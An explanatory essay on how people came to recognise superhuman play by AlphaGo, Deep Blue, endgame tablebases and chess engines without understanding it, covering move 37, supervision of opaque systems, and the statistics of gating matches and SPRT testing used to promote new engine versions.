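# Recognizing superhuman game play without understanding it

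## What happened at move 37, and who understood it at the time?

Computer programs now play chess, Go and most other classic board games better than any human. People accepted this because the programs won, often years before anyone could say why particular moves were good. In most crafts, the judge knows at least as much as the person being judged, so a master can point out a student's errors, but nobody can judge the best game programs this way. Companies that build AI systems now face a similar problem when they decide whether a new system should replace the current one, because their staff may be unable to follow everything the new system does. Games are a good starting point because nobody disputes who won.

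The best-known case is a single move in a game of Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to fence off more territory than the other. A player has about 250 options at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective. Go was hard to program both because it had so many options and because positions were hard to evaluate. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces, but all Go stones are worth the same, so for decades Go programs could hardly estimate who was winning.

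AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Fan Hui then advised the developers while they prepared it for Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Lee looked through the Fan Hui games and judged the program to be as strong as a top amateur. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, he was unsure only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Lee and AlphaGo played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, and Lee resigned the first game.

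### The fifth-line shoulder hit

In game 2, on 10 March, AlphaGo played Black, and its move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, counting from the edge of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, where the attacker builds a wall and the defender gets only a thin strip of territory. Against a stone on the fourth line, the exchange looks poor for the attacker because the defender gets a thicker strip. Teachers had warned students against such exchanges for generations, and to the people watching in Seoul, AlphaGo seemed to be giving territory away.

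Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan (top-ranked) professional, was commenting in English. In *What was so great about Move 37*, a question thread on the forum LessWrong, a viewer recalled that Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming that somebody had entered the move wrongly. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reported that he lost after 211 moves, called himself speechless at the press conference and said he had never felt he was leading.

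Redmond, a 9-dan commentator, disagreed with Lee about who had been ahead for much of the game. He told the American Go E-Journal the next day that Lee had had a pretty good chance up to the middle game, and that AlphaGo had then built its advantage almost before one noticed. He also admitted that he still did not "really understand the mechanics of" the shoulder hit, even though a DeepMind programmer had gone through the files and told him that it was a very unlikely move on the edge of the program's search.

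Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, partly explained move 37 the same day by connecting it with another unusual AlphaGo move, a peep (a small threat to cut two stones apart) at move 15. Professionals usually save that peep for much later and never play it without first extending along the bottom. In Kierulf's reading, AlphaGo made the extension late, at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 then made the whole sequence work, gaining about ten points of territory. This explains something move 37 did, but not why AlphaGo's way of playing there was better than the ordinary way, which is what a student would want to know.

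Lee's comment on the move was more about the program than the position. He had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

### How AlphaGo came to choose it

AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but the way its parts worked together led it to play a move that humans avoided.

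The first part is the policy network, a neural network that takes in a position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves strong players had made in 30 million positions from their games. DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, a process called self-play, and adjusted it towards the moves that won. DeepMind used the games from self-play to train the second part, the value network, which takes in a position and estimates who will win, an ability earlier Go programs had lacked.

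During a game, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) ties the two together. The program runs a large number of simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step of a line it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result so far of the lines that went through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. When a line reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and a fast, crude playing routine plays the game out to the end. The program blends the two results and uses them to update Q for every move along the line. When time is up, it plays the move it has tried most.

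The formula explains how a move with a tiny P can still be chosen. Suppose that the policy network gives a natural-looking move a probability of 0.3 (an invented figure) and a strange one 0.0001. At the start, the natural move's bonus is 3,000 times as large, so the search tries it nearly every time. After 2,999 tries, its bonus has shrunk to 0.3/3,000, or 0.0001, the same as that of the untried strange move. From then on, the choice between them depends on their estimated results.

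Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable*, used DeepMind's description of the system to work out which part was responsible for move 37. The crude playing routine had learned from human positions, so she reasoned that the high estimate for the move must have come from the value network, and therefore from self-play. This is a sensible inference, but she drew it from the published design and had no log of the game. She also concluded that the move was not inevitable. A second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have found such moves in self-play, and even the same AlphaGo could have missed this one because it drew some moves at random during its search. DeepMind's own people could not have predicted it either. One of AlphaGo's creators said that they had "no idea what moves it will come up with" (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*).

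AlphaGo had two successors. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned only by playing itself, starting with random moves. It had a single network with a policy output and a value output. CWI's *AlphaGo*, a page of game records at the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, reports that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. It also reports that a larger network, after 40 days and 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which was later and much stronger than the version Lee played. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, starting each time with only the rules.

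### What "one in 10,000" measures

Retellings of move 37 nearly always mention a probability of one in 10,000, and they often misstate it. Google published the figure just after the match, writing that on DeepMind's data the move had a one-in-10,000 chance "of being played by a human". The number almost certainly comes from the policy network trained on human games. It means that a strong human player in that position would choose that point about once in 10,000 times.

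The one-in-10,000 figure for move 37 was the network's estimate of how often a human player would make the move. Some people mistake it for AlphaGo's chance of winning. It also doesn't mean that AlphaGo took a gamble, or that AlphaGo was unlikely to play the move once its search had run. Google DeepMind's page on AlphaGo is ambiguous because it gives a one-in-10,000 chance "of being used" without specifying by whom. SMARTmania's version, that the move would occur to one person in 10,000, is closer, but it describes how many people would think of the move rather than how often they would play it.

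The low probability also doesn't show that the move was good. Most moves that strong players almost never choose are bad, and the network gives those tiny probabilities too.

The probability a network gives move 37 depends heavily on whose games it learned from. KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, learned through self-play. Its main developer answered the LessWrong question at length and reported that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, which is 2,500 times the human figure. For a network trained on self-play, the fifth-line shoulder hit is one of the first moves to look at. The developer added that the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. The lines that follow are fairly plain, with no sharp tactics to calculate, although people tend to imagine that the machine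 found the move by brute calculation.

### Was the move decisive?

On the tenth anniversary of the match, DeepMind's chief executive called move 37 "decisive" and wrote that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*).

Analysis with stronger engines does not support him. According to KataGo's developer, the evaluation of the position hardly changes through move 37 and the moves next to it. Both players had other options that were about equally good, and Lee's reply was fine. Another contributor to the thread reported that current engines rate the move as very good but not the best, and that KataGo considers Lee's answer at move 38 optimal. An earlier analysis, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), was slightly more favorable to move 37, finding that KataGo would have made one other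 exchange first and then played the same move. The two findings are compatible, since an engine that rates several moves almost equally may prefer a different one from version to version. These are informal, unrefereed reports of engine runs, but KataGo is free and anyone can repeat the analysis.

Hassabis may still be right that the stone turned out useful. A stone can prove useful a hundred moves later even if playing it did not raise the player's winning chances, because a different good move at 37 would have led to a different game in which some other stone was useful. The move was decisive in the ordinary sense only if AlphaGo would probably have lost without it, and the engine analysis gives no reason to think so. Google DeepMind (2017) had put the matter better nine years earlier, when it wrote that AlphaGo's greatest strength "is not any one move or sequence".

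Discussing Lee's loss in game 2, Redmond spoke of a few slack moves by Lee and an advantage for AlphaGo that built up very subtly. This fits what KataGo's developer has seen over years of watching engines play. Human professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights, but he has never heard of one who beat them at accumulating small advantages over a whole game. Lee probably lost that way, through a long series of trades that were each slightly worse than they looked.

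### Move 78

By 13 March Lee had lost three games and the match. AlphaGo was ahead in game 4 too, by roughly ten points according to Go Magic, with a big framework along the top of the board. At move 78 Lee wedged a white stone between black ones. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, played several more poor moves and resigned after move 180. Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant" in Google's game-by-game log, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). The Chinese champion Gu Li called it a divine move.

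The wedge was praised before it had been fully analyzed. That same day, a reply in apetresc's (2016) forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, noted that two commentators on another broadcast had been unable to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by Monday Redmond had gone over the game again and was convinced that the move "didn't actually work". DeepMind's senior people had gone through the key positions with him after the game and again over breakfast, and they were still trying to understand the program's error. Analysis with modern engines supports this view, and Go Magic writes that Black was still winning comfortably after the wedge.

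At a talk in Seoul in March 2026, Lee said that he would never have played move 78 against a human. He played it purely to trigger a bug in AlphaGo, knowing that it went against everything he believed about the game, according to 김 (2026), in *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”*. The following month, also in Seoul, Hassabis described move 37 as a display of machine creativity and move 78 as a display of human intuition, as 김 (2026) reports in *이세돌, 10년 만에 허사비스와 재회…"알파고 이후 바둑의 세계 바뀌었다"*. His description of move 78 is more flattering than Lee's own.

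Google gave move 78 the same estimate as move 37, one in 10,000. AlphaGo's search used the same kind of probabilities in its selection formula to anticipate the opponent's replies, so a reply that humans almost never play would have received very few simulations. AlphaGo may therefore have steered into the position without examining it properly. This is a guess based on the design, and it probably doesn't explain the whole mistake. AlphaGo still answered wrongly at move 79, when the wedge was on the board and the search could start from there, so its judgement of the new position was probably at fault as well. beSUCCESS, a Korean technology outlet, quoted DeepMind as saying that weaknesses are hard to find "from internal evaluations alone", which was why the company had come to Seoul.

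### Knowing that it is stronger, and knowing why

AlphaGo won game 5 and the match 4–1. Players put numbers on results of this kind with the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. If one player's rating is higher by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of one half. The formula also runs backwards. AlphaGo Zero scored 0.89 against AlphaGo Master over 100 games, and the difference that predicts 0.89 is 400 × log₁₀(0.89/0.11), or about 363 points. Nobody needs to look at a single move to work that out, and the gating matches that decide whether a new version of a program replaces the old one depend on the same kind of counting.

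Five games are not many, though. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five with a probability of 6/32, or about 19%. A cautious spectator in March 2016 had good reason to think AlphaGo was stronger, but some room for doubt, which later results removed. Around New Year 2017, an improved version played 60 fast games online against many of the world's best professionals and won them all. An equal player would do that about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. In May it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0. Handicap games can also indicate how wide the gap is. In 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat KataGo by two games to one after starting with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz, in *Go Lives*, describes as worth roughly one extra move at the start.

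Spectators who could not evaluate the position could be surprised by move 37, but they could not tell whether it was a deep move or a blunder. Moves 37 and 78 were equally improbable, both drew gasps, and the player who made each one won the game, yet move 37 was sound and move 78 had a refutation. In game 5 AlphaGo made another strange move early on. Google, which built the program, wrote in its log for the day that the move looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea.

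Outcome-based recognition means judging from results that a player or system is better, without following its reasons. Comprehension means being able to say why a move or choice is good, in a way that helps with new cases. The person who started the LessWrong thread proposed a fair test of comprehension. After reading a proper explanation of move 37, they wanted to be able to pick out, from a set of similar boards, the ones where such a move would be a good idea, and explain why.

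By that standard, almost nobody comprehended move 37 in 2016, and it isn't clear that many people do today. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could usefully explain it in words. He thinks professionals now have a better feel for such moves, mostly because they have practised with the engines and against people who practise with them. They partly understand the moves, since this feel helps them in new positions but they could not write it down for a student. Lee told an interviewer in 2024 that learning Go from AI was like looking at the answer sheet, as The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reported. At the talk in March 2026, he said he could no longer bring himself to question a move that an AI had played.

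## How did chess players come to trust engines they could not follow?

Chess players had faced the same problem long before AlphaGo. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, an IBM chess machine that examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), most experts expected another clear win. He lost 3½–2½ and misjudged at least two of the machine's moves during the match.

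### Kasparov misreads Deep Blue

Deep Blue had White in game 2 and was slowly squeezing Kasparov's position. At move 36 it could have won two pawns by advancing its queen, and The Independent's *Chess* reported at the time that grandmasters watching the game predicted it would. Programs of the 1990s nearly always took material when they could, and Kasparov used this to bait them. Deep Blue instead traded a pair of pawns and then put its bishop on e4, blocking the pawn whose advance was Kasparov's only hope of counterplay.

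After game 3, Kasparov told the audience that only the world's best players could find the bishop move. He suggested that humans might have been making Deep Blue's moves. IBM denied this but released the machine's detailed logs only after decommissioning it. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* notes that the dismantling did nothing to calm suspicions.

Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, had a simpler explanation. Deep Blue normally took about three minutes per move, but it took about 15 on this one. At first the queen raid scored highest, but its score dropped as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would get too much activity in return for the pawns. The bishop move kept White's gains without allowing that activity. Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to find all of this. A week after the match, Kasparov praised the machine for "a very human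 sense of danger".

Later engines (programs that analyze and play chess) made the move look less special. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the chess journalist Albert Silver (2015) checked the position with the best engines of the day, and they chose the same move as Deep Blue. They also rated the queen raid as good, as long as White followed it with the same bishop move. Deep Blue had more than one way to keep a large advantage, so its choice was weak evidence that a grandmaster had secretly helped.

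Near the end of the same game, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square. Kasparov could then have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks, but he resigned. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), his aide Mig Greengard explained that Kasparov might have tried his luck against a human but assumed that this computer would never allow a draw. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the perpetual check was slightly too deep for Deep Blue's search. Deep Blue therefore chose both the excellent bishop move and the bad king move by the same kind of search, which reached the important consequences of the first but not of the second.

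A popular story traces Kasparov's trouble to game 1, which he won. Deep Blue's 44th move, with a rook, was so bad that its team resigned straight afterwards. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told the writer Nate Silver for his book *The Signal and the Noise* that a bug had made the machine play a random move. He repeated this to Foo, and added that he had heard Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. In Silver's version, Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence, and this led to his defeat in game 2.

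Campbell was in a position to know about the bug, but he told Foo he was only guessing about its effect on Kasparov. According to Greengard, Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no influence on his later play. Schaeffer and Plaat don't mention the move in their account of game 1. The bug is probably real, but its effect on Kasparov is unproven. Some retellings also merge the two games. TIME, for example, presents the bug as the possible cause of the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating, although that move came in game 2.

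Even without the bug, the match shows how single moves can mislead. Kasparov mistook a sound machine move for human play, and then mistook a machine error for sound play. Spectators faced the same difficulty with AlphaGo's move 37. The score of Kasparov's match was not much better evidence. The machine's 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, but six games are very few, and Kasparov had resigned one drawn position and lost the last game after a well-known opening blunder.

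### A table that is always right

People could doubt whether Deep Blue was as good as it looked, but an endgame tablebase leaves no such doubt because it stores the result of perfect play from every possible position with a few given pieces. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built an early one for king and queen against king and rook. He explained the method to Friedel (2018) in *How God plays chess*.

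The program works backwards from the end of the game. It lists all the legal positions and marks with a 0 each one where the player to move is in checkmate. Then it takes back one move from each of these to find the positions where the player to move can give mate at once, and marks them with a 1. Next it looks for positions where every legal move leads to a position marked 1. The player to move there cannot escape, so these get a 2. The program repeats these last two steps until it finds nothing new to mark.

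If d is the mark on a position, the rule is:

- d = 1 + the smallest mark among the lost positions that the player can leave the opponent in, if there are any;
- d = 1 + the largest mark among the positions that the player can reach, if the opponent wins in all of them.

The winner takes the quickest route and the loser takes the slowest. Positions with odd marks are wins for the player to move, positions with even marks are losses, and positions that never get a mark are draws. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program needs the results for those endings too.

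Thompson's computer took half a day to work through the 1.9 million positions. The highest count for any position was 61 half-moves, so the player with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to capture the rook. Checkmate takes at most 35 moves in total.

Anyone can follow this argument and see that the table must be right if the program has no errors, even without understanding any of the moves in it. Such a proof is a firmer basis for trust than the results of a sample of games.

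As the tables grew to cover more pieces, players understood less of the play in them. With five pieces on the board, including the kings, the longest forced mate takes 127 moves. With six it takes 262, and with seven it takes 549. The last figure comes from tables that researchers at Moscow State University completed in 2012. In the longest wins, hundreds of moves pass without a capture, and no grandmaster can explain the purpose of most of them. Friedel calls the play in these larger tables "completely incomprehensible".

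### What people managed to learn from the tables

Masters had always considered queen against rook a fairly easy win. In 1977 Thompson brought his table to a computing congress in Toronto, where Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, described its construction as the ultimate in "hammer and tongs" methods. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, took the queen and tried to beat it. They failed again and again. (Friedel dates the table to the early 1980s, which must be too late.)

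In 1978 Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, tried to win the endgame against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which used the table. The rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Browne gave up the first game as a draw after 45 moves. He then prepared for a rematch and won it by taking the rook on move 50, according to *Mark Rubery Chess*. Perfect play never needs more than 31 moves, so he took at least 19 more than necessary.

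Browne did it with a method that people can learn. DavidMMIX points out in *Browne v Belle* that the last 16 moves repeatedly use zugzwang, in which a player would be safe if he could pass but has to move and spoil his position. The attacker drives the enemy king and the rook close beside it towards the edge, then makes a quiet move that forces the defender to separate them. The queen can then often check the king and attack the rook at the same time. Peter Leko, a future top grandmaster, found a winning method at 14. He failed against the computer one evening at Friedel's house, worked out the strategy in bed in the dark and won flawlessly at breakfast.

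John Nunn, an English grandmaster, made the most systematic attempt. In the 1990s he wrote several books on endings using Thompson's tables, searching them for positions on which the rest of the play depends and for patterns simple enough to remember. One such pattern is the "third-rank defence" in queen against rook, where the rook stands on the third row from the defender's edge and stops the enemy king from crossing. A defender can use this without knowing anything else in the table. The attacker's best way to break it is harder to state as a rule.

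Two bishops against a knight was harder still. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up near the corner, and for more than a century most textbook authors accepted that it held the draw. Thompson's table showed in 1983 that the bishops can break this set-up and win from most positions, taking at most 66 moves. Players could quickly learn the new result, and they knew that they first had to force the knight out of its corner, but nobody reduced the long manoeuvres that follow to a plan that a player could carry out reliably. The world chess federation still trusted the tables enough to change its rules, and for a few years it allowed 75 moves instead of 50 in this ending and some others.

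A tablebase also doesn't show how hard a position is to play, which matters to players. Rook and bishop against rook is normally a draw, and a tablebase labels it as one, but the defence is so difficult in practice that the English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won the ending 27 times out of 27.

### Michie's human window

In Toronto, Berliner and Day had wanted to ask the program for the key ideas behind its defence, but neither it nor Thompson could answer, because the table contained no ideas. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, said it had "no conceptual interface".

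His account of what was missing starts from two extreme ways of playing an ending, which van Emden and Vellino describe in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. One is a program that is given only the rules and searches every line to the end. It is short and easy to check, and a person can understand it but could never carry it out, because there are far too many lines to follow. The other is a full table, in which a person could look up a move as in a telephone directory, but the entry gives no reason for the move.

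Programs between these extremes use intermediate goals, such as "drive the enemy king to the edge", and search only far enough to reach the next one. A person can both understand such a program and follow its procedure. Michie called this overlap the human window. He wanted programmers to aim for it wherever people would have to supervise a machine, even if a program outside the window played just as well.

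Michie's main example came from a steelworks. In the 1970s the Dutch company Hoogovens automated a rolling mill, in which a slab of hot steel passes through a series of rollers that must run at carefully matched speeds. The automatic control did not perform well enough, so the company kept its operators as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a fault. The operators couldn't make sense of what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was running correctly, and once they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when it went wrong. Michie concluded that supervising a program is usually impossible when its programmers wrote it only for performance, and he worried about air-traffic control and nuclear power stations. In a related MIT thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) argued that the less people can comprehend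 a large system, the more they are forced to trust it.

The best reply is that Michie's chess example needs no supervisor. A tablebase is provably correct, so a grandmaster who overrides it can only do harm, and rewriting it in human concepts could make it worse. One could also read the Hoogovens case as an argument against half-informed supervisors and for improving the controls until nobody has to intervene.

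This reply works for tablebases because the rules of chess are complete and the table records the correct result exactly. Even there, the proof covers only the result. Thompson found that in drawn positions his program would give up its queen for a rook, because the game was still a draw. No human would do that against an opponent who might make a mistake. In a steel mill, a sensor can fail or the mathematical model can be slightly off, and the supervisor is there for those cases. Michie's argument is therefore strongest where no proof covers the situations that matter.

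Van Emden and Vellino add that programs inside the window can also use computing resources more efficiently, because they balance memory against calculation. But they concede that even the cheapest computers can now store the whole queen-against-rook table. Efficiency alone therefore gives programmers little reason to write programs that people can follow.

### Engines become the referee

Nobody has solved the full game of chess, so an ordinary engine comes with no proof that its moves are best. At the 1997 match between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, a screen showed the audience evaluations from Fritz, a commercial program, as one more opinion. In game 1, Fritz's evaluations differed greatly from the experts', and the commentators liked to make fun of computer moves.

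By 2010 the roles of human and machine had largely reversed. A $50 program on a laptop could probably beat Kasparov, judging by published ratings, and people following the world championship online often knew more about the state of play than the players did, as *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) observed. The change came about because programs kept winning, and because further play or analysis increasingly favoured the machine when it disagreed with a human about a position.

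The same match also showed why users needed to be careful. At move 40 of the last game, Viswanathan Anand looked 11 moves ahead and saw that an ending with a king and three pawns would be winning. After a few minutes' search, many programs rated his move a blunder that allowed a draw, and their owners complained about the move in chat rooms. Anand was right, and he won the game and the title. An engine's first evaluation can change when it searches longer, or when someone plays the moves on the board so that it searches from a later position.

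Published analyses also show other checks. Albert Silver compared several engines before reaching a view on Deep Blue's move. When few enough pieces remain, analysts can check moves against tables of perfect play. *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, by Krush, Regan and Hodges, used such tables to check human analysis of the ending of Kasparov's internet game against a team of thousands of voters. Analysts have also used engines to correct champions' own books. ChessBase's *Endgame riddle Fischer vs Spassky game 10 Spassky could have drawn* used them to revise the analysis of a 1972 ending that Kasparov and the Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman had both annotated. These examples show how careful analysts work, but they don't establish how often busy professionals do the same.

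An engine's evaluation is easiest to check when it refutes a move. If a player's intended move loses a piece, the engine only has to show the reply for the player to see the problem at once. Van Emden and Vellino guessed that a grandmaster with a reasonable move in mind would want reasons before switching to a better one displayed by a program. Analysis at home is a partial substitute for those reasons, because he can try any alternative and see how the engine answers. After enough tries, he may understand the move or may just have run out of objections.

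The difference between trusting a move and understanding it matters in opening preparation, where players use engines to choose moves and then memorize them. Players can't consult the engine during the game, so if the opponent leaves the memorized line, a player who never understood the position has to find the next good move alone.

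## How does a match show that a new version is stronger?

Each time developers change an engine, they have to decide whether the new version should replace the current one. They decide by having the two versions play each other and counting the wins.

### AlphaGo Zero's gating match

AlphaGo Zero made this decision automatically hundreds of times during training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the process in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* as a loop of self-play, training and evaluation, with all three running at the same time.

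In each round of self-play, the current best network played 25,000 games against itself, using 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search for each move. For the first 30 moves, it chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had tried them, so that the games varied. For every position, the program stored those proportions and the winner of the game.

The training part drew positions from the latest 500,000 games. It adjusted the policy output towards the proportions from the search, and the value output towards the actual winner. Every 1,000 training steps, it saved a copy of the network as a candidate.

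Each candidate then played 400 games against the current best network. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network, generated the self-play games from then on, and became the opponent for later candidates. DeepMind set the threshold above 50% "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

### What the gate lets through

A 55% score corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, since 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) is 34.9. But a candidate can score 55% by luck, or miss it by bad luck despite being stronger.

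To calculate how often this happens, assume that there are no draws and that the candidate wins each game with the same probability p, whatever happened in the other games. Over 400 games it will win 400p on average, with a standard deviation of √(400p(1−p)). For a candidate exactly as strong as the current network, that is 200 wins, give or take 10. It needs 221 wins to score more than 55%, about two standard deviations above the average, and it gets there about 2.0% of the time. (If exactly 220 wins were enough, the figure would be 2.6%.)

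KataGo's gate was much easier to pass. It required only 100 wins out of 200 games (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*), so a network of equal strength passes slightly more than half the time. The table shows the same calculation for both gates.

| Candidate's true win rate | Elo difference | Passes AlphaGo Zero's gate | Passes KataGo's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −35 | less than 0.01% | 9% |
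| 50% | 0 | 2.0% | 53% |
| 53% | +21 | 20% | 82% |
| 55% | +35 | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% | more than 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's gate almost never promoted a weaker network, but it rejected most small improvements. A candidate that was 21 Elo points stronger failed four times out of five. These rejections did less harm than it might seem, because training continued from the latest network whether or not it had passed, so small gains could add up until a later candidate was clearly better.

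Lucky passes weren't a serious problem either. The three-day run had 700,000 training steps and therefore about 700 candidates. Even if every candidate had been only as strong as the network it played, about 14 would have passed, and replacing a network with an equally strong one does no harm.

KataGo's gate mainly stopped networks that had become clearly worse. It also needed little computation. Its games used 300 search positions per move, and later 400, so a whole match needed roughly a tenth as much search as an AlphaGo Zero match. At the project's peak, gating used 2 of its 28 graphics processors.

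The assumption of no draws is safe here because White gets 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point rules out a tie. The assumption that the games are independent is more doubtful. In its gating matches, AlphaGo Zero always played the move it had searched most, so games could vary only through small random effects in the search, such as the random rotation of positions before the network evaluated them. If some games were near copies of others, 400 games would provide less evidence than 400 independent ones. In the extreme case where each game was repeated four times, a network of equal strength would pass about 14% of the time instead of 2%. Wu's gating games varied more because they used different board sizes and rules, and the program chose its moves with some randomness.

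### AlphaZero drops the gate

AlphaZero had no gating match. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version for self-play. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, West, Maire and colleagues (2019) built a smaller program on the same plan, and they identify this as the main difference between AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero.

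A program could keep improving without a gate to check whether its latest version was better, because the improvement came from the search. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network would choose by itself, and training then teaches the network to choose those moves directly. The next search starts from a better network and finds still better moves.

AlphaGo Zero's final network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 when it used search. So even if a network had got slightly worse in the last update, search would still have given it much stronger moves to learn from. The other half of the training signal was who won, which the rules of the game determined regardless of the network's evaluation. Old games also softened the effect of a bad update, because one round of self-play made up only a twentieth of the games in the training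 pool.

None of this guarantees that every version will be better than the last, but the results were good. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, a lead of about 78 Elo points. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this a slight and interesting advantage. The result shows that a program can reach that level without a gate, but not that the gate was useless, because AlphaZero differed in other ways. For example, it learned from twice as many positions per training step and did not use the symmetry of the Go board.

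### Stopping a match early

A match with a fixed number of games wastes games when one side is obviously better and has far too few when the difference is tiny. After 400 games without draws, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate extends about 5 percentage points either way, or about 34 Elo points. Developers of a mature chess engine look for gains of a few Elo points, which a match of that length can't reliably detect.

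Developers could instead keep playing until the confidence interval no longer includes 50%. For a candidate scoring 55%, this takes about 384 games, so a single check would be about as strict as AlphaGo Zero's gate. But checking repeatedly makes it more likely that the interval will exclude 50% by chance. With ten equally spaced checks, two equal players will wrongly appear different about 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a single check. With no limit on the number of games, this will eventually happen.

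The sequential probability ratio test solves this problem by accounting for the repeated checks from the start. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess engine, use a version of this test to decide which changes to accept. Their testing system, Fishtest, spreads the games across many contributors' computers.

As the engine-testing guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains, the developer first chooses two hypotheses about the Elo difference between the new version and the old one. H0 might be that the difference is 0, and H1 that it is 6. The developer also chooses two error rates: α, the risk of accepting the change if H0 is true, and β, the risk of rejecting it if H1 is true. After each game, the system adds the following to a running total:

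log(probability of this result under H1 / probability of this result under H0).

Testing stops when the total rises to log((1−β)/α), where the change passes, or drops to log(β/(1−α)), where it fails. With both error rates at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. At either limit, the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

*Getting SPRT right*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, includes a worked example with hypotheses of 0 and 6 and error rates of 5%. The new version had 716 wins, 591 losses and 2,163 draws. Each win added about 0.028 to the total, and each loss subtracted about the same. The 125 extra wins therefore added about 3.4, and the draws together subtracted about 0.4. Fishtest calculated the total as 2.99, just above the limit, so the change passed after 3,470 games.

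The new version scored 51.8% in that example, which corresponds to a gain of about 12.5 Elo points. That is probably an overestimate, because a test that stops when the results look good tends to stop on a lucky run. The test is designed to decide whether to accept a change, and Stockfish's developers use a separate formula to estimate the size of the gain.

The thread also shows that the result depends on how "6 points" is defined. Another testing program, cutechess, calculated a total of 4.37 from the same games because it converted the Elo figures differently. Both programs would have accepted the change, but in a closer case they could have reached different decisions.

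Tests get much longer as the hypotheses get closer together. Michel calculates in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference* that a test with a gap of 6 points takes about 28,000 games on average in the worst case, when the true difference lies halfway between the hypotheses. The length is proportional to 1/gap², so a gap of 3 points would take about 113,000 games. A change at the halfway point also has only an even chance of passing, because the error rates apply at the two hypotheses and don't guarantee a 95% chance of a correct decision for every change.

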